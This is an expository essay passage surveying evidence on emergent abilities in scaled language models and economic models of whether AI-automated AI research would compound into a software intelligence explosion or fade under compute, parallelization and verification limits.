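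*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a LessWrong post, tried to predict the abilities of larger models by plotting GPT-3's benchmark scores against loss and extending the trends. This method works only for tasks on which scores are already rising. A more sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning but remain weak at actual abstract reasoning. Language models have since become very good at reasoning, though not through scale alone.

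Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that people treat two claims as one. The first is that loss falls along a power law with scale. An experiment could refute this, but it matters little by itself. The second is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. This is the claim people care about, but no result can refute it unless someone names the abilities and the scale in advance.

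Gwern made one such prediction in a footnote, calling it irresponsible. If GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would happen in 2027. Compute has grown much more slowly, but if algorithms have improved threefold a year, effective compute has already reached Gwern's figure. Models are far above human level at many tasks and below it at others, and matching people at predicting text has not turned out to be a clear threshold for human-level intelligence.

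### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

From 2022, researchers argued over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected published results for several families of models and plotted scores against training compute. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

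| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3 |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA |
| Answering questions across 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM |

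The last case is the strongest evidence for scaling. GPT-3 had failed at this task, and OpenAI suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general kind of model and about eight times as much compute.

But the table is poor evidence for one general threshold. The last ability to appear took nearly 30,000 times as much compute as the first, and the thresholds also differed between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Wei and colleagues said that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

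Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of a correct digit raised to the fifth power:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
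|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The skill improves steadily as models grow, but when only fully correct answers count, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance.

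They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in small image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough metric.

This shows that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. The rise can still matter. A company that needs correct sums gets little from a model that gets about four out of five digits right, so strict scoring may be closer to what users experience. As scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024, the paper also doesn't show how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

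Later work suggests that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on two sets of exam questions throughout training. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point and then rose, both on accuracy and on two continuous measures. This partly reconciles the two sides, because the loss can fall smoothly while an ability still has a fairly definite starting point. But the threshold is a level of loss, which developers can reach with a larger model, more text or better algorithms.

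*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance can affect whether a model learns a skill. The same small models were trained repeatedly from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, again on a continuous measure. Some runs learned to add longer numbers and others didn't. Where that happens, a larger model may just be more likely to learn the skill, and an experimenter who trains one model of each size can mistake this for a sharp threshold. Small models can also change abruptly within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found several continuous measures of a model's output shifting together.

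These experiments concern narrow skills or very small models, and researchers still disagree about larger models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third view, from Lu and colleagues, that the supposedly new abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats how suddenly these abilities appear as contested. None of the three views includes a point at which general intelligence appears all at once.

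### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast from scaling in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His method was to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute:

1. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by about 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude.
2. Over the same period, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
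3. By the end of 2027, effective compute would probably grow by about another 5 orders of magnitude, from larger training runs and better algorithms.
4. Another jump of the same size from high-school level would produce something like an expert, able to do the work of an AI researcher.

He added that developers would gain by "unhobbling" their models, for example by giving them tools and time to think. He wrote that believing this required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

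The forecast growth in effective compute has been fairly accurate so far. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 4.7 orders of magnitude in four years.

The forecast is weak where it converts effective compute into school and job levels. Labels such as "preschooler" for GPT-2 are impressions rather than measurements. GPT-4 fitted its high-school label badly, since it had more knowledge of law and medicine than any teenager but failed at some tasks that children find easy. The method also assumes that the step from high-school student to researcher is as large as the step from preschooler to high-school student.

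The scaling laws can't settle whether human-level intelligence appears once a system is large enough. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, five orders of magnitude more compute reduce a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.12, and five more reduce it to 0.63. The two reductions are proportionally equal, but the second is only a little over half as large in absolute terms. On Gwern's argument, the last reductions in loss may matter most, so the second could be more important. The line in Aschenbrenner's graph is straight only because he spaced the labels evenly.

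### Scaling since 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the first public test of the next step up in computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, estimated that it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and found it a little better at everything. OpenAI reported that it scored 71% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% on a mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The much smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 80% on the science test and 87% on the mathematics competition.

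The scaling laws predict only about an 11% lower loss from ten times the compute, so the release was not clear evidence that scaling had stopped working, though many people took it that way. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a tenfold increase covers a fifth of the distance from high-school student to researcher. The comparison with o3-mini was stronger evidence against the view that pretraining, the initial training to predict text, would be enough by itself to reach human-level intelligence, because another method had produced larger gains in mathematics for far less money.

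That method combines longer reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer costs more to produce. Developers now scale this training too, so compute still matters a great deal, but the thresholds that Cotra and Aschenbrenner expressed in terms of pretraining have become harder to interpret.

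The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale more than forecasters assumed. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

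They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. They extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage to the scale of 2023 and estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and that Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the roughly 3,360-fold gain the researchers could account for. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain might be about twentyfold.

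If compute grew more slowly, measured progress in algorithms would therefore probably slow too. Researchers might also miss a valuable idea because its benefits would hardly show in an experiment that uses little compute. The large factors are uncertain because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend across several orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning.

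The fastest recent gains have come on a test that its designers meant to be hard to beat by scaling. In 2020 Gwern suggested using something like François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to measure what ordinary benchmarks missed. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, so memorised facts help little. *ARC-AGI-2* reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

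The third version puts the solver in an unfamiliar game without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% by November. Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one that suited OpenAI's models better.

A rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months may have causes other than a threshold in size. Companies changed their training methods, data and supporting software as well as their compute, and for Astra the setup alone accounted for 30 points. Long tasks also magnify small gains. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time, and at 98.5% per step it will succeed 74% of the time. Whatever the cause, a score near zero is poor evidence that an ability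 is years away.

### One jump, a gradual climb, or a threshold for research

Little evidence suggests that general intelligence appears in a single jump. Abilities have appeared at very different scales, better methods have let smaller models achieve several of them, and some of the jumps disappear when performance is measured more finely. An ability that is still missing might make many others possible at once, as language perhaps did for human ancestors, but scaling laws don't show how much compute that would take.

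The evidence, including the fairly steady growth of time horizons, fits much better with AI passing people on one task after another. If this continues, AI will already be far ahead of people on most tasks by the time it matches them on nearly all. The climb could still be quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

There is still a threshold for doing AI research, and it could be fairly sharp even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. If people did the rest at their usual pace, automating 80% of research would make it 5 times faster, automating 95% would make it 20 times faster, and automating 99% would make it 100 times faster, so most of the acceleration would come from the last few percentage points. The amount of compute needed to reach this threshold depends on which parts of research still need people and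 on whether experiments can keep up.

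## Once AI does the research, does progress compound or fade?

If AI took over the last few percent of AI research, the pace of progress would jump. Whether it then kept rising would depend on two opposing effects. Each improvement adds to the AI workforce or makes it more capable, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Most recent arguments about a software intelligence explosion use a model from growth economics to weigh these effects against each other.

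### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented the second effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress. Prices or crop yields can therefore follow a steady trend while the research effort behind them grows rapidly.

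Better AI could produce more AI researchers, whereas a better variety of wheat doesn't produce more plant breeders. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Progress would therefore fade only if ideas got harder to find faster than the workforce grew.

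### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the model as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software. If it doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A improves.
- **E** is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how fast and how well they work.
- **λ** (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
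- **β** (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, the same effort always buys the same percentage improvement. If it is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the last.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. For A to grow at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour, a ratio called the returns to research effort, *r*. If a field's workforce doubles and its software doubles 1.4 times, *r* is 1.4.

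Full automation ties E to A. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, the exponent in the last line is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down.

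The step E = kA is simple for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Other improvements make AI more capable but not more numerous. Chan and colleagues admit it is questionable to assume that these increase research labour in the same proportion. They also leave out compute and data.

### Compounding and fading, with numbers

In their example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. When software doubles, research becomes about 2.0 times harder, but the doubled workforce does about 2.6 times as much work. The pace therefore rises by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long training efficiency has recently taken to double.

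The table compares this with two other cases. Both keep β at 1.01 but lower λ, to 1.01 in one and 0.62 in the other.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth | 16 days | 4.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.6 years |

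In every column, software ends up 512 times better after nine doublings. With *r* at 1.39, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. With *r* at 0.61, progress is less than a tenth as fast as at the start, even though AI still does all the research and improves itself.

The tenfold figure applies only to the end of the 17 months, because most of the acceleration comes late. Averaged over the whole period, progress is about 2.4 times as fast as it would have been at a constant pace. If the equation held indefinitely, A would become infinite after 19 months.

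Yudkowsky's halving series is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. If each doubling took 50% more work than the one before, β would be about 0.58 and *r* about 1.7.

### What the historical data say about r

The values in this example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. They estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each subfield as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Starting from deliberately vague assumptions, they calculated which values of *r* best fitted both.

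The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end was just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, spanned the threshold, so they were consistent with progress either fading or accelerating.

Papers are a crude measure of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's inputs. Each year from 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency improved threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, *r* is about 0.96. Two reasonable methods therefore give estimates on opposite sides of 1.

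Both methods could give estimates that are too high or too low. OpenAI draws on academic research, and academia has probably added people and chips more slowly than AI companies have. Including academia would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas borrowed from another, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. Most estimates also omit improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r* too. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, more capable AI would add more to research than the model assumes.

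The main reason to expect a lower *r* is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from that growth, and some algorithms help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In a software intelligence explosion, researchers would not have growing compute to help them. Ho and Whitfill show that one simple adjustment for a fixed stock of chips divides all their estimates of *r* by three, which puts every one below 1.

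A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It implies that 512 times as many researchers would do over 6,000 times as much work, although larger groups usually duplicate more of it. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still usable even though the data can't determine either number separately. That hope is reasonable for deciding whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If *r* stayed at 1.39 and λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If λ were 0.6, it would take about three years.

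### How quick and how large

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same framework in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that the returns to software research could well be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden then estimated how fast such an explosion would be and how far it would go before software reached its limits.

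Davidson and Houlden's scenario starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. Because the AIs would share the existing supply of chips, Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to speed up by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They based this range partly on answers from AI researchers, which implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, and partly on a simple economic model, which gave 15.

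They then needed a value of *r* for the period after the jump. They began with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add: more efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Subtract: compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Subtract: no larger machines on which to find new, easy ideas | 1.7 |
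| Subtract: returns get worse before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 for *r* is close to the threshold, and most of the adjustments used to reach it are much larger than the gap. The first doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

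The last main input is how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as Cotra's lifetime anchor. If the first AI to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They widen that gap to between 100 and a million times, then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways of learning better than people do. For example, an AI could study relevant material all day, prepared by an excellent teacher, and its copies could directly share what they had learned. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. They acknowledge that this is the most speculative part of the model.

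In the model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limit and reaches zero when it gets there. Many runs with randomly chosen inputs gave these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here includes gains from both compute and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years.

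Compounding contributes little to the typical result. With every input at its median, the equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, or a little over three years of overall progress. The pace starts at eight times the recent rate, rises by about a sixth over three months, and then declines. If it had stayed at that initial rate, software would have doubled 32 times. The median forecast therefore depends on the initial jump, and sustained acceleration matters mainly for more extreme outcomes. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

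In Chan and colleagues' example, by contrast, full automation brings no jump, and the whole tenfold speed-up comes from compounding.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this view relies on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. According to a *Summary* of the paper, one of his five reasons is that prolonged exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, which deserves very low credence until there are many excellent reasons to believe it.

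Progress may also fade because good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad points to drug and agricultural research, where returns have diminished rapidly, and to slowing progress in computer hardware. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Both the difficulty of research and the size of the workforce compound. In Chan and colleagues' example, research is about 545 times harder after nine doublings, but progress is still 11 times faster than at the start. Thorstad's argument about ideas succeeds if β is larger than λ, and the experience of other fields gives some reason to expect that. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in AI software, which is one reason they expect *r* to fall. Slower progress in hardware matters less here, because a software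 intelligence explosion is assumed to happen while the stock of chips hardly grows.

His point about the burden of proof holds up better against anyone who is confident of an explosion. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals include values below 1, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs is also below 1. But these figures don't justify assigning acceleration a very low probability either, since the central estimates from published papers are all above 1.

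Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than most of these forecasts make. Davidson and Houlden give only a one-in-five chance of ten years' progress in one year, and think thirty years' progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. Their model measures software by how much research labour it supplies, and the historical estimates of *r* measure training efficiency, so neither measures intelligence. Ord suggests calling the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. Even a reliable finding that *r* is above 1 would therefore not show that having many more AI researchers leads to the superintelligence that Thorstad doubts.

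### The time between generations

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every small gain in software immediately speeds up research. In practice, AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this process the "generation time" and shows that it can matter more than the size of the improvement.

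Suppose that λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, as before, but the company puts improved software to work only once every three months. After 18 months, software is only 18 times better, compared with about 1,900 times in the continuous version, because each group of AI researchers works at its original ability for three months. Reaching 1,900 times takes another year. Growth still accelerates, but it does not become infinite in finite time, however large *r* is.

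Ord proves a general rule for growth in steps. Capability becomes infinite in finite time only under two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The improvements add up to an unlimited total.

Both conditions must be met, since exceeding one doesn't make up for missing the other. The first is harder to meet. If round n takes 1/n months, infinitely many rounds take infinitely long, so even enormous improvements in each round can't produce infinite progress in a finite time. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and even improvements that get smaller every round can be enough.

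The time needed for each round of improvement differs greatly between kinds of research. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, and doubts that companies can bring the time per round in the important loops arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks it plausible that progress will first accelerate as AI replaces slow human steps and shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would grow exponentially at a much higher rate than before, and eventually level off.

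The shape of the feedback matters even when improvement is continuous. In the growth equation, any exponent on A above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, but that result depends on the choice of formula. Ord gives the example of AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their total number. Growth is then proportional to A × log(A), so capability outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. In continuous models, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth to infinity, but it is the usual result of strong feedback when improvement comes in steps.

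A measurement of *r* today therefore can't settle what will happen later, because the outcome depends on returns over the whole process. An *r* above 1 at the start could soon fall below 1, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's median case. Ord still counts a value above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but considers it limited, especially because the measurements are rough and the outcome is very sensitive to *r* near the threshold.

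METR's time horizon can also be a misleading measure. It could in principle become infinite just because an AI had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI still couldn't learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Ord therefore recommends tracking generation times directly, and suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report them. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July.

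## Could limits on computing power or time stop the feedback?

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to research. Real AI research also needs data, chips for experiments, time to run them, and people to do what AI can't. If AI labour became abundant while one of these stayed scarce, the shortage would limit the pace of research. How much the shortage slowed research would depend on how well extra AI labour could make up for it.

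### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

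If labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, the standard formula becomes:

research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ compute + 0.5 ÷ labour)

With both inputs at 1, research effort is also 1. If compute stays there while labour grows without limit, the second term disappears and effort reaches 2. An infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research. Higher elasticities give very different results:

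| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this implies for a software intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates in the long run whenever *r* is above 1, regardless of the fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, so *r* must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and above 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight.

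If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

A ceiling can still be high, such as 16 times the original effort at an elasticity of 0.8 with equal weights. The 900-fold increase in labour in Davidson and Houlden's scenario would then speed up research about eightfold, which happens to match their median. But if each doubling of software made research about twice as hard, progress would return to near its old pace after three or four doublings. Complementarity of this kind would therefore prevent an explosion but allow a sizeable burst of progress.

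### What AI companies' spending shows

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They compared wages and the rental price of chips with the amount of research compute each company used per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw operations, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

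They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, dividing a company's research compute by the compute in its main training runs. As frontier models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Yet labour's share of spending fell, which suggests that companies could not replace experiments with relatively cheaper labour. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the left-and-right-shoes case.

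Neither estimate is reliable. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

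Whether limits on computing power would stop the feedback depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. A company that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the frontier size can do a thousand times as many, but that number doesn't grow if its stock of chips is fixed. To sustain the feedback, AI would have to keep getting better at designing experiments, choosing which to run and extrapolating from the results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements hardly show at small scale, which is a reason to doubt that this would be easy.

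AI companies could provide better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper version of the trial could use AI workers instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

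### Tasks that still need people

A similar ceiling appears if AI can't do every part of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much a unit of compute produces on a task AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. In its model, a fixed number of people do the remaining tasks, and the share AI can do never reaches 100%.

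The tasks left to people limit the speed of research, however efficient AI becomes. But the maximum speed doubles each time people's share of the work halves. If that share halves every time software doubles, the rising maximum can just offset research becoming twice as hard. If the share shrinks faster, progress can accelerate even if research is never fully automated.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of the whole economy, in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Human-only tasks would therefore stop the feedback only if AI remained unable to do some essential part of research.

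Even a process that passes the threshold may not stay above it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computing cost, perfecting that part only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The paper predicts that this unevenness will cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part holding it back.

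### Work that has to happen in order

Extra researchers also help little if each step has to wait for the one before. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements. In the usual growth equation, a large enough team could do it, because doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

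Some of the calculations in AI training runs and experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so they have to be done in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any of them. If an experiment takes two weeks and its result determines what to try next, the company will get through about six rounds in three months whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million, although the larger group can try more ideas in each round. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that frontier training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027, which would keep this delay from growing but wouldn't remove it.

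Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work, but copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also expects that adding agents will lead to more repeated work, and therefore expects real self-improvement but no fast takeoff.

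AI teams have advantages that could considerably raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together. New copies start with everything the others have learned, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Developers could also make the copies more varied in their approaches than people are. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number, but still expects a limit.

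After that, the outcome depends on how fast "parallelization technology", such as software for managing teams of agents, improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

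Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, but that past growth rates can't be used to predict when. Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and tracking their progress over a fixed period.

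### Where can AI check its own work?

AI can improve quickly by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check each attempt with little computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts that AI will help most with making models cheaper to run and getting better performance out of existing ones, and less with designing new architectures, which take a lot of computing power to test.

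| What AI is trying to improve | Possible check | Fast and automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a program | Run it and time it | Yes |
| Pretraining data or architecture | Train a model and measure its loss on text it hasn't seen | Automatic, but slow at large scale |
| Ability to learn something new | Test a trained model on an unfamiliar video game | Automatic, but the model has to exist first |
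| Judgement about which research direction will pay off | Wait for the results, perhaps for years | No |

The feedback could therefore be narrow. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, and at mathematics, games and software, while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to judge. A narrow acceleration would still be important, but it would not by itself lead to superintelligence.

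The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In a November 2026 essay, quoted at length in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he argued that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields, and both offer answers a computer can check. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve similarly at AI research.

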